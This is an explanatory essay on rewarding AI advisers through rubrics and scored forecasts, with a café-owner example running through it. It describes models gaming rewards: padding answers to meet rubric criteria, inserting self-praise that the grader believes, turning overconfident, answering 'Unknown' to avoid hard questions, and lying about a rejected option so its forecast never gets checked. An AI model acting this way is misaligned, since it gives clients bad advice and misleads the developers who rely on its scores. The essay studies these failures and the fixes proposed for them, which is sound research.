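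These results warrant caution for several reasons. All the judges are language models. The panel agreed with medical and science experts about as much as experts agree with each other, but that check covered whether answers met particular criteria, not which of two answers was better. Each setup had only one training run. The proposed explanation rests on a correlation, since nobody retrained the model on rubrics with a different balance between criteria for what to include and criteria for what to avoid.

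The judges without the rubric also had criteria. Their instructions were to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and mark down an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong. Judges with those instructions will tend to rate long answers lower. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts and by 1.02 on the team's own prompts, so the size of the effect depends on the questions.

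### Knowing when to stop

Having three frontier models mark every criterion at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the model being trained. They call this sign the *self-internalization gap*.

1. Put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to the question.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to those answers with the rubric in the prompt.
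3. Compute the same average without the rubric.
4. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average over 300 questions.

The result is normally negative, because the model is less likely to write these answers when it hasn't seen the rubric. It approaches zero as the model learns to write the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

In all four runs, the gap tracked the outside panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak verifier, the training reward peaked only at or near the end of the run, so it was no use for deciding when to stop. The gap stopped closing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

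The answers written with the rubric did not get worse during training, so a decline in their quality does not explain why the gap closed. In the weak medical run, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, while the model's answers without the rubric never scored above 0.38. Even before training, the model scored about twice as high with the rubric in its prompt as it ever did without it. The rubric gives away much of the answer, because many criteria state the fact they require.

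For the same reason, the gap can't show what a rubric leaves out. In the strong medical run, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet the judges liked the resulting model's answers less than the original's.

### Adding up the marks

Missing criteria may explain only part of the harm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that much of it comes from the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for failing the one important criterion by meeting several unimportant ones. A correct decision to send a patient to hospital may earn only as many points as a reminder to drink water, though the reminder is far easier to produce.

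The incentive can be measured before any training. When researchers edited answers to 300 medical questions, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same medical criteria, combining the marks in different ways and repeating the training three times for each. "Coverage" in the table is the score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria. "Appropriateness" is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

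| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with triple weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria, with credit only for meeting the whole group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
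| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for the case. Shorter answers and different weights made little difference, but grouping the criteria or giving one overall mark made a larger one, which supports the paper's argument. This result also fits the finding in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a single mark worked better than a weighted sum.

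Still, the best of these rewards recovers only about 40 percent of the loss and leaves the model far below where it started. The paper attributes the remaining loss to the groups still being added up. The loss could equally come from things that no criterion mentions, which is closer to what Mahmoud and colleagues propose. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

In the café rubric, a developer could group the rent comparison with wages and the length of the lease, and give credit only to answers that get all three right. The bad answer would then earn nothing for the comparison.

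The reversal doesn't happen in every field. When two judge models compared answers without a rubric, both usually preferred the untrained model in medicine and almost always preferred the trained one in writing. In science they disagreed. Among the pairs where each judge reached a clear decision, one preferred the untrained model 1.2 percent of the time and the other 90.3 percent. A held-out judge can therefore be an unreliable check too, and using only one is not enough.

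### Can better rubrics fix this?

Supporters of rubrics can reply that these failures come from bad rubrics, and that rubrics are easy to change. If 90 percent of a rubric's weight rewards inclusion, developers can write more criteria about what to avoid. If a model finds a loophole halfway through training, they can add a criterion to close it.

So far there is little evidence for writing more negative criteria in advance. Gunjal and colleagues' trained model scored 37.2 percent on HealthBench whether or not the rubrics included pitfall items. They guess that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes a model will make. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the reweighted rubric, which included some penalties for needless medical tests, did no better than the ordinary one. But the voiding conditions, such as "fails if it delays urgent care", added 2.3 points of appropriateness.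 Nobody seems to have tried a rubric with a roughly even balance of positive and negative criteria.

Updating the rubric during training gives better results than keeping it fixed. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) started with rubrics written by people. At each training step, a language model compared eight pairs of answers, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turned the differences that the rubric didn't cover into about eight new criteria per prompt, which counted towards the reward immediately.

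The new criteria were meant to catch habits that appear only in training. Earlier researchers had noticed one such habit, self-praise, in which an answer includes a line such as "The following advice is the most relevant" and the grader treats the claim as true. Some of the new criteria targeted gaming, including one against "over-specification and over-enumeration".

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference model's. The starting model won 30.0 percent of the time, training on the fixed human rubrics raised this to 46.4 percent, and updating the rubrics raised it to 55.0 percent. But AlpacaEval also reports a win rate corrected for answer length, which was 28.2 percent for the starting model, 28.0 with the fixed rubrics and 30.4 with the updated ones. The correction removes the whole gain from the fixed rubrics and most of the gain from the updated ones.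 On GPQA-Diamond, where length doesn't matter, the starting model scored 34.7 percent, the model trained on the fixed rubrics scored 36.2, and the model trained on the updated ones scored 38.1.

Fan and Yoon revise existing criteria instead of adding new ones. Between training stages, their system puts more weight on the groups of criteria that the model fails most often. It also rewrites vague wording, for instance changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a rewrite only if it brings the judge's marks closer to a reference panel's and a reviewer model confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. The judge must also find the required content in the answer before it gives credit.

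Revising the rubric during training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 8.83 to 13.02 on the accuracy part of HealthBench's hardest questions. With a fixed rubric, the same training algorithm reached 10.56 and a different algorithm reached 13.28, though each figure comes from a single run. A fresh model trained on the finished rubric reached only 9.04. The revisions therefore seem to help by targeting the model's current mistakes, rather than by producing a better definition of a good answer.

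Researchers can also test a rubric for loopholes before training begins. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one language model write bad answers that still meet every criterion. If a judge model confirms the defect, another model repairs the rubric so that the bad answer fails, and this repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that put Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for unrepaired ones and 74.0 percent for the best rival method. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

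Other methods keep the list unchanged but make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides criteria at random during training, and *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritizes checks that a program can run.

An attacker model would probably produce something like the bad café answer, and the repair model might add a criterion about wages. But neither model could catch the lease error without the document, or determine how much the owner values her evenings. To account for her preferences, someone would have to add "asks the owner what she wants" to the checklist and mark down every answer that doesn't ask.

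## Rewarding forecasts that come true

The café owner's till will eventually show whether her second shop sells £11,000 a month, but no document or checklist can show this in advance. If the adviser gives a probability that the shop will meet this target, developers can wait, compare the probability with what happened and use the result as a reward. The reward then depends on the shop's actual sales rather than on a document or a judge's opinion.

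### Turning advice into a forecast

A forecast that anyone can score needs a precise question, a date and a source that will settle the answer. Forecasters use the word *resolution* for the official decision on how a question turned out.

"The new shop has real potential" has none of these. The sales forecast in the café answer comes closer, and a careful writer could turn it into the question "If the shop on Mill Street opens on 1 May, will its till record at least £11,000 of sales in October?" That still leaves open whether the figure includes VAT and what happens if a burst pipe shuts the shop for a week. The forecast about the flats has a bigger gap, because "people will be living in the flats" comes true when one tenant moves in, and the owner needs far more customers than that. She would learn more from asking "Will council records list at least 100 of the 140 flats as occupied on 31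 December?"

The value judgement about her evenings won't convert at all, and the sales question never resolves if she decides not to open.

### Why honesty gets the best score

The *Brier score* is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the adviser actually believes the shop has a 70 percent chance of meeting the target.

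| Stated probability | Score if the shop meets the target | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Claiming 90 percent costs as much on average as shrugging and saying 50. In general, with a true belief q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Misreporting doesn't change the first part, and the second part is zero only when p equals q. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs.

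Some scoring rules look sensible but don't reward honesty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and o, a forecaster who believed an event was 70 percent likely would expect an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70 percent and only 0.30 for reporting 100 percent, so training on that rule would teach a model to exaggerate its confidence.

The *logarithmic score* is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. In the café case, the expected score is −0.61 for reporting 70 percent and −0.76 for reporting 90 percent. Reporting 100 percent risks a score of minus infinity, so developers who train on this rule usually cap the probabilities or the penalty.

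A proper score rewards knowledge as well as honesty. Suppose a count of passers-by would show that the shop's chance is either 95 percent or 45 percent, with both equally likely beforehand. An adviser who gets the count and reports honestly can expect a Brier score of about 0.15 instead of 0.21 (lower is better), which is a reason to get the count.

### From a score to a market

The economist Robin Hanson turned the logarithmic score into a prediction market, known as the *logarithmic market scoring rule*. The market always displays a current probability. Anyone can replace it with a new one, and when the question resolves, that person receives

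b · (ln p_new − ln p_old),

where each p is the probability given to what actually happened and b sets the size of the stakes. A negative result is a loss.

Suppose b is £100, the market stands at 50 percent, and the owner's accountant believes the shop has a 70 percent chance of meeting its target. If she moves the market to 70 percent, she gains £33.65 if the shop meets the target and loses £51.08 if it doesn't. Given her belief, that is an average gain of £8.23. If she moves it to 90 percent, she gains £58.78 or loses £160.94, an average loss of £7.14. She does best on average by reporting her true belief, for the same reason as before, since the old probability is fixed and she can affect only her own logarithmic score.

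In practice she buys shares that each pay £1 if the shop meets the target. The price starts at 50p and rises as she buys. It reaches 70p after she has spent £51.08 on about 85 shares.

Somebody who has counted the passers-by might then move the market from 70 percent to 85. That person earns money only for improving on 70 percent, and anyone who repeats the current probability earns nothing. The sponsor who set up the market pays for the total improvement from the first probability to the last. This payment can never exceed £69.31 if the market starts at 50 percent.

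On large exchanges such as Polymarket, people trade shares with one another, and the price of a share implies a probability. Levy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* that a price of 70 cents for a share that pays a dollar if the event happens implies a 70 percent chance. Researchers take many of their practice questions from such exchanges and use the prices as a standard to beat.

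### Training on resolved events

Training is slow if developers have to wait for events to happen before scoring forecasts. Most researchers therefore use questions about events that happened after the model's training data ends, so the developers already know the outcome but the model shouldn't.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while it was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned, stated a probability and received the negative of its Brier score as a reward. They used each question only once, in date order, because a model trained repeatedly on the same questions learns their outcomes. In a second round, they added 100,000 machine-written questions.

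For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) wanted more questions than people write on prediction markets. They had a language model write up to three short-answer questions from each of about 248,000 news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. Their filters removed all but 52,183 of the 745,000 questions. The model being trained had to answer each question and give the probability that its answer was right.

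In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the logarithmic score to forecasts on yes/no questions made from news. A separate language model with access to later articles determined how each event turned out, without seeing the forecasts. This second model can make mistakes, but the model in training can't exploit them by writing persuasively, as it could with a judge that reads its answers.

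In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast events that had not yet happened. Each evening their software produced 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas would be between 84 and 85°F. The models searched the web and gave probabilities. The following evening the software looked up the outcomes, calculated the Brier scores and updated the models.

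| Study | Model size | Training questions | How far ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion | 10,000 from Polymarket, then 100,000 machine-written | From a random date while the question was open |
| Chandak and colleagues | 8 billion | 52,183 from news, 2,000 from the forecasting site Metaculus | News articles stop a month before resolution |
| *Future-as-Label* | 32 billion | 5,120 from news | Days to several weeks |
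| Han and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion | Up to 500 a day for 8 days | One day |

### What the training achieved

In all four studies, forecasts improved on questions not used in training. The table below gives the Brier score and the *calibration error* from two of the studies. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and the calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Lower is better for both measures, and only rows about the same questions are comparable.

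| Questions | Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,265 from Polymarket | Untrained 14B model | 0.215 | 0.09 |
| | Trained model, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.06 |
| | OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.09 |
| | Market price | 0.151 | 0.04 |
| 293 from Metaculus | Untrained 32B model | 0.247 | 0.22 |
| | Trained model | 0.179 | 0.10 |
| | Untrained 235B model | 0.211 | 0.19 |

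The Polymarket rows come from Turtel and colleagues. Their small model beat o1, then a leading reasoning model, but did much worse than the market. Its forecasts may still have contained information that the market price didn't reflect. In a simulation that placed one bet on every test question at the market price plus a cent for costs, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39.

The Metaculus rows come from *Future-as-Label*. The 27 percent improvement is large, but the untrained model was hardly better than always forecasting 50 percent, which would score 0.25. On the study's own machine-written questions, the improvement was 19 percent. All the study's authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind the method, so an outside replication would be useful.

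Chandak and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model on 302 questions from news outlets that they hadn't used in training. It got a better Brier-type score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model fifteen times its size. It also gave more correct answers than a 235-billion-parameter model, so the training did more than make it less confident. Han and colleagues saved a copy of each model after every day of training and tested all the copies on the same 500 questions. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over the eight days.

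Chandak and colleagues found that some of the benefit carried over to tasks that aren't about the future. Their model also became better calibrated on trivia questions and on two tests of science and general reasoning, without training on any of them. A developer can use this calibration to make a model say "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below a threshold such as 10 percent. For the café owner, well-calibrated confidence about the terms of a lease could be as useful as well-calibrated confidence about sales.

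The model's forecasts also contradicted one another less, although consistency was not part of the reward. On yes/no questions about events up to 2028, one measure of logical inconsistency, based on how much a bettor could win from the contradictions, improved by 44 percent, and another improved by 19 percent.

### When the answer leaks

All of this assumes that the model didn't already have the answer. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish two ways the model can get the answer in advance. In *parametric leakage*, its original training data included the outcome. In *feature leakage*, the question or the material supplied with it reveals the outcome.

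Choosing events that happened after the model's training data ends prevents parametric leakage, provided the developers know the cutoff date. Chandak and colleagues trained a model made by Qwen, which gives no official cutoff date, and the model's answers about it were inconsistent. They therefore tested only on events after the model's release.

Feature leakage is harder to prevent. Publishers update old articles without changing the date, and a search engine may rank a page highly because of something that happened later. Chandak and colleagues therefore avoided search engines and used monthly snapshots of the news. The questions were another source of leakage, since more than 40 percent of those that had passed the earlier checks contained the answer, even though the question-writing model had been told not to include it. When the researchers trained the forecasting model on unfiltered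 questions, it got worse at forecasting, presumably because it had learned to look for the answer in the question.

The selection of questions in a dataset can also reveal their answers. For example, someone who collects resolved questions in 2026 will find "Will the shop on Mill Street close before 2030?" only if the shop has already closed, since otherwise the question is still open. A model could learn that the answer to such questions is always yes. Turtel and colleagues dealt with this by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

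Live questions avoid the problem because their outcomes don't exist yet to be leaked, but they have other drawbacks. In *FutureWorld*, the software discarded an average of 36 percent of questions because they had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time. Late and postponed events therefore tend to drop out of the training, although delay is one of the main things a builder's client or a shopkeeper needs to forecast. The models could also look up the odds on prediction markets, so they may have partly learned to find the odds and repeat them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this access could give the models a substantial advantage, and leave its effects for later work.

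### Luck and overconfidence

A single outcome is a noisy measure of how good a forecast was. If the shop's true chance is 70 percent, an adviser who says 90 percent gets a better Brier score than an honest one seven times out of ten. The honest adviser scores better on average, but it takes about 84 such questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

Yes/no questions make this worse, because a model can be right half the time by guessing. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. This is why Chandak and colleagues asked open questions, such as the name of a prime minister, which a model can rarely guess correctly. But training on open questions alone didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes/no questions, so they added some yes/no questions to the training data.

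Levy measured the effect of noise with school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model learned from the answers themselves. A second learned only from yes-or-no outcomes drawn at random, with the answer as the percentage chance of a yes. After 512 examples, the first model got about 75 percent of problems right and the second about 65 percent. A model rewarded only for using the right format got about 67 percent, so the noisy outcomes taught the second model nothing useful. When Levy trained models on real resolved questions, they ended up answering 50 percent every time.

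That experiment was small, and the larger studies show that models can learn from outcomes. In October 2026, Levy added a note about a flaw in the training algorithm that probably weakened these results.

The flaw can make a model overconfident even when the scoring rule is proper. Suppose again that the true chance is 70 percent, and the model has produced two forecasts, one of 70 percent and one of 90. If the event happens, the bolder forecast scores better by 0.08. If it doesn't, the bolder forecast scores worse by 0.32. That loss is less frequent but large enough to give the honest forecast the better average score. But the standard version of the algorithm divides each forecast's lead over the group average by the spread of scores in the group, which makes the gain and the loss count equally. Because the bolder forecast scores better seven times in ten, training pushes the model towards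 it.

Turtel and colleagues saw this happen. With the division, 39 percent of the model's forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, the model's reasoning described the probability as "almost zero", and its final forecast was 0.000. Without the division, 8 percent of forecasts were that extreme, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke down into nonsense. The researchers then penalized foreign-language passages, gibberish and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

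In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) discuss avoiding the noise by rewarding agreement with the market price instead of the outcome. A price of 70 cents gives the model more information than a single yes. Levy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters this way on the 512 busiest questions on Polymarket, and it came closer to the market's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. But the test didn't measure how well the model predicted events. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained only on prices will struggle to do better than the market, and suggest using prices where similar events are rare and outcomes where they are common. Prices also can't be used for questions that no exchange covers, such as one about a café on Mill Street.

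### Answering "Unknown"

Open questions cause a different failure. For these, Chandak and colleagues adapted the Brier score so that an answer with stated probability q scores 2q − q² if right and −q² if wrong. If a model's best guess has a chance c of being right and the model honestly states q = c, its expected score is c², which is only 0.0025 for a guess with a 5 percent chance.

Answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero earns 0, which is almost as good as attempting a hard question and requires no reasoning. The model trained on this reward alone gave that answer on about 40 percent of questions. The scoring rule was proper and the model's stated confidence was accurate, but the model no longer attempted hard questions.

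Rewarding only correct answers left the model so overconfident that it would have scored better by always claiming zero confidence. The researchers instead added 1 point for each correct answer to the Brier-type reward. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being correct then has an expected reward of 0.0525, about 21 times as much as before. The model still does best by reporting its probability honestly, because the extra point doesn't depend on q. "Unknown" fell to about 4 percent of answers, accuracy improved, and the Brier-type score was as good as before.

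An adviser trained on a badly balanced reward could develop the same habit of giving honest but uninformative answers. It might tell a shop owner that it's impossible to know how a new shop will do, which she could have worked out herself.

### How AI forecasters compare with people

These training studies used small models. The best AI forecasters of late 2026 are about as good as the best human ones on short-term questions.

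AI forecasters are usually compared with *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that in October 2025 superforecasters still outperformed every model on ForecastBench, a benchmark that continually adds new questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported that several AI systems' scores had become statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). On questions drawn from prediction markets and similar sites, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

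Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasting, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat. The institute has announced a new human round for autumn 2026.

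The other objection is that forecasters can score well by copying. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous author, calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than this, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, scoring 76.6 and 75.6 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better, against 70.9 for copying. So the best AI system probably adds something to the price, as the best people do, but most entries don't.

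These two objections have little force in Metaculus contests, because people and AI systems forecast the same new questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

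These results are only weak evidence that rewarding outcomes works. The contests show that AI can forecast well, but not how much of that ability came from training on resolved events. Cassi's system, for instance, gets much of its strength from searching for recent news and combining the forecasts of several models.

### Does the skill reach long-range advice?

The café owner's question covers two years of business, but the training questions covered a day, a few weeks or the life of a Polymarket bet. None of the four studies checked the accuracy of forecasts made years ahead.

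The nearest evidence is the improved consistency on questions running up to 2028. Chandak and colleagues cite earlier research in which more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, so this is encouraging. But it isn't a test of accuracy, because a model can be perfectly consistent and wrong, for example by giving every new shop a 95 percent chance of success and a 5 percent chance of failure.

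Forecasting skill also may not carry over to every kind of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. The sales forecast is conditional because it includes "if you open." Alexander also notes that top forecasters, human and AI, keep underestimating progress in AI itself. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, and it did. Skill at forecasting ordinary news may not help much in a field that is changing quickly.

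Training on longer-range forecasts would be the obvious remedy, but it conflicts with the precautions against leakage. A model can practise on a two-year forecast with a known outcome only if its training data ends at least two years ago. Lee and colleagues point out that such models are less capable and less up to date. They also warn that questions from a short period share its peculiarities. A model trained on questions from a year of steady growth may learn that shops usually do well.

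The topics are also narrow. News articles and exchanges cover elections, prices, sport and appointments, but rarely the sales of a single shop. Chandak and colleagues removed questions with numerical answers, which would exclude "How much will the shop take in October?" They also left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them, and a page of advice is more like a long-form forecast than a one-word answer.

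In all four studies, somebody other than the model chose the questions. A model that writes advice chooses its own, and a proper scoring rule doesn't stop it from choosing easy ones. A 99 percent forecast that the shop will sell some coffee in its first month has an expected Brier score of about 0.01, while the honest sales forecast has 0.21. Averaging the two gives 0.11, so padding an answer with safe forecasts improves its score, just as adding truisms improves factual precision. Developers could prevent this by setting the questions themselves, or by rewarding only improvement on a baseline forecast, as the logarithmic market scoring rule does.

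For business advice, private records might be a better source of questions than the news. Lee and colleagues suggest training on past events that models recall poorly, and models can't recall records that were never published. A bank that lends to small shops will have thousands of business plans on file, along with repayment records. Developers with permission to use these files could train even a current model on two-year forecasts, though they would have to watch for years such as 2020, because the model already knows how cafés in general fared then. However, the files would mostly cover owners who went ahead with their plans, so developers could learn little from them about how the same people would have done if they hadn't.

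## When the adviser can influence what gets scored

Nobody can score a forecast about a rejected option, because nobody sees how that option would have turned out. An adviser can exploit this because its advice influences which option the client takes, and therefore which of its forecasts anyone will check.

### How an accurate forecaster can give bad advice

Suppose the café owner wants her monthly takings to be £11,000 higher by October, and will choose whichever option is more likely to achieve that. Opening the second shop has a 60 percent chance, and staying with one shop has a 5 percent chance. The adviser knows both figures and is rewarded according to the Brier score (lower is better) of its forecast for the option she chooses.

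| Forecast if she opens | Forecast if she stays put | What she does | Adviser's expected Brier score | Her chance of reaching the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (honest) | 5% (honest) | Opens | 0.24 | 60% |
| 2% (a lie) | 5% (honest) | Stays put | 0.0475 | 5% |

The lie improves the adviser's score by a factor of five and takes away most of the owner's chance of success. Nobody can detect the lie, because she never opens the shop.

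A proper scoring rule rewards an honest forecast for the option the decision-maker takes, but not for the one she rejects. An honest forecast's expected score, q(1 − q), where lower is better, is lowest when q is close to 0 or 1, so the adviser gains by steering her towards options with predictable results. A 5 percent chance of success gives the same expected score as a 95 percent chance, but new businesses rarely have a 95 percent chance.

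### Decision markets and random choices

Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which the client runs one prediction market for each option, takes the option with the best forecast, and cancels all bets in the other markets.

These markets also pay experts for improving on the previous forecast, but that doesn't remove the incentive to mislead. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market's forecasts are a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she reports this, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the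 worse investment, and she expects to be paid for correcting the solar forecast.

In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that a better scoring rule can't solve this problem if the client always takes the option that looks best. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that their theorem covers a single adviser and *symmetric* rules, which treat all outcomes alike and so don't depend on which ones the client wants.

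Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, found what a decision market needs instead. A rule that makes honesty the uniquely best report exists if and only if the client gives every option some chance of selection, whatever the final forecasts are. Their rule divides the usual score by the probability of the option she took:

score = s / d.

Here s is the ordinary proper score for that option's forecast, and d is the probability that she chose the option. An option with a 1 percent chance of being chosen is scored only one time in a hundred on average, but its score is then multiplied by 100. The two effects cancel, so the adviser expects the same score as if every option could be tried and every forecast checked.

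Suppose the café owner takes the better-looking option 99 percent of the time and the worse-looking one 1 percent of the time. The honest adviser now has an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.0475, or about 0.29. The lying adviser has an expected penalty of about 0.62, because the rare occasions when she opens anyway expose the lie.

The theorem assumes that experts care only about the average score for their current forecast. This means they have no stake in what the decision maker chooses, and they don't plan to mislead other experts now and profit by correcting them later. The theorem also assumes they believe that she will choose at random.

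That last condition causes the most difficulty, because she must sometimes choose an option she expects to be worse. The less often she does, the more extreme the payments become. If she chooses such an option with a probability of 1 percent, one badly wrong forecast can carry a penalty of about 90, compared with a maximum of 1 under the ordinary Brier score. As the smallest probability she gives any option approaches zero, the possible loss to whoever runs the market grows without limit. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad option, and that training a model with tiny probabilities requires enormous amounts of data.

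Few people would let a random number decide whether they sign a two-year lease, so random choice is more practical for developers who train on many small decisions, such as which of two menus a café should try for a week. It would also give them records of similar clients who took different options, which they could use to estimate the average difference between the options.

### Paying for the client's success

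Randomness becomes unnecessary if the adviser's reward depends on how well the client does. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which rewards of this kind give the adviser an incentive to be honest. The adviser recommends an option and states the value the client should expect from it. The client follows the recommendation, and the adviser's reward depends on the stated value and the result.

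One simple version for positive values, with m as the stated expected value and y as the value she actually gets, is

reward = m · y − m² / 2.

If the true expected value is μ, the average reward reaches its maximum of μ²/2 when m equals μ. The adviser therefore gains both by stating the value honestly and by recommending the most valuable option. If reaching the owner's target counts as 1 and missing it as 0, the expected reward is 0.18 for recommending that she open now and about 0.001 for recommending that she stay put.

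Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret such rewards as shares in the client's project. The adviser buys more shares by stating a higher value, and each additional share costs more than the last. It stops buying when the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth, so the value it states reveals its estimate.

They prove that, apart from edge cases, a rule that never encourages bad recommendations can't strictly reward honesty about anything in the outcome forecast except the expected value. If value means profit, for example, a certain profit of £20,000 has the same expected value as an even chance of gaining £60,000 or losing £20,000, so the rule can't reward the adviser for telling her which one she faces. If it also rewarded accuracy about the spread of outcomes, the adviser would again prefer options whose outcomes are easy to predict.

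Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, argue that a suitably scaled accuracy bonus can still make full forecasts honest. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem has to hold for every possible set of beliefs, so a fixed bonus will reverse the ranking of some options of nearly equal value. But a small bonus limits the client's loss, because the adviser will never give up more of the client's value than it can gain in bonus.

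Measuring the client's value is the harder problem. The theorems assume that the adviser knows what the client wants and that someone can assign a number to what she got. For the café owner, that means deciding how many pounds an evening is worth. If a developer uses her satisfaction rating instead, the model has an incentive to influence the rating. Hudson warns that payment by results can fail when outcomes change what the client wants or her ability to report it honestly.

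Many advisers also have interests of their own. The letting agent earns a fee only if she takes the unit, and an AI adviser built by a lender might have been trained to favour loans. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows how to compensate an expert when the decision goes against its interests. This restores honesty, but the method assumes that her decision doesn't affect the event being forecast, and her decision does affect the shop's sales.

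### Using more than one adviser

A developer could also separate the recommendation from the forecast. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, one expert recommends an option and earns a share of the client's success. Another forecasts the outcome of that option and is rewarded according to the Brier score. The client always follows the recommendation, so the forecaster can't gain by trying to steer her. A developer could assign the two jobs to separate models, but the café owner would have to ignore the sales forecast when deciding. If a pessimistic forecast can change her mind, the forecaster again has an incentive to steer her.

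Hudson keeps forecasts for every option but makes two advisers compete. Each one's reward is the other's Brier score minus its own, so their rewards always add up to zero. If both are honest, each has an expected reward of zero whichever option the owner chooses, and neither gains by steering her toward the predictable one.

The owner acts on the more optimistic of the two forecasts for each option. Suppose one adviser claims that opening has a 2 percent chance, and its rival reports the true 60 percent. She opens, and the adviser who lied expects to lose 0.34 to its rival. Overstating the chance for staying put also fails. If she believes the inflated forecast, the other adviser can report the true 5 percent and win by being more accurate.

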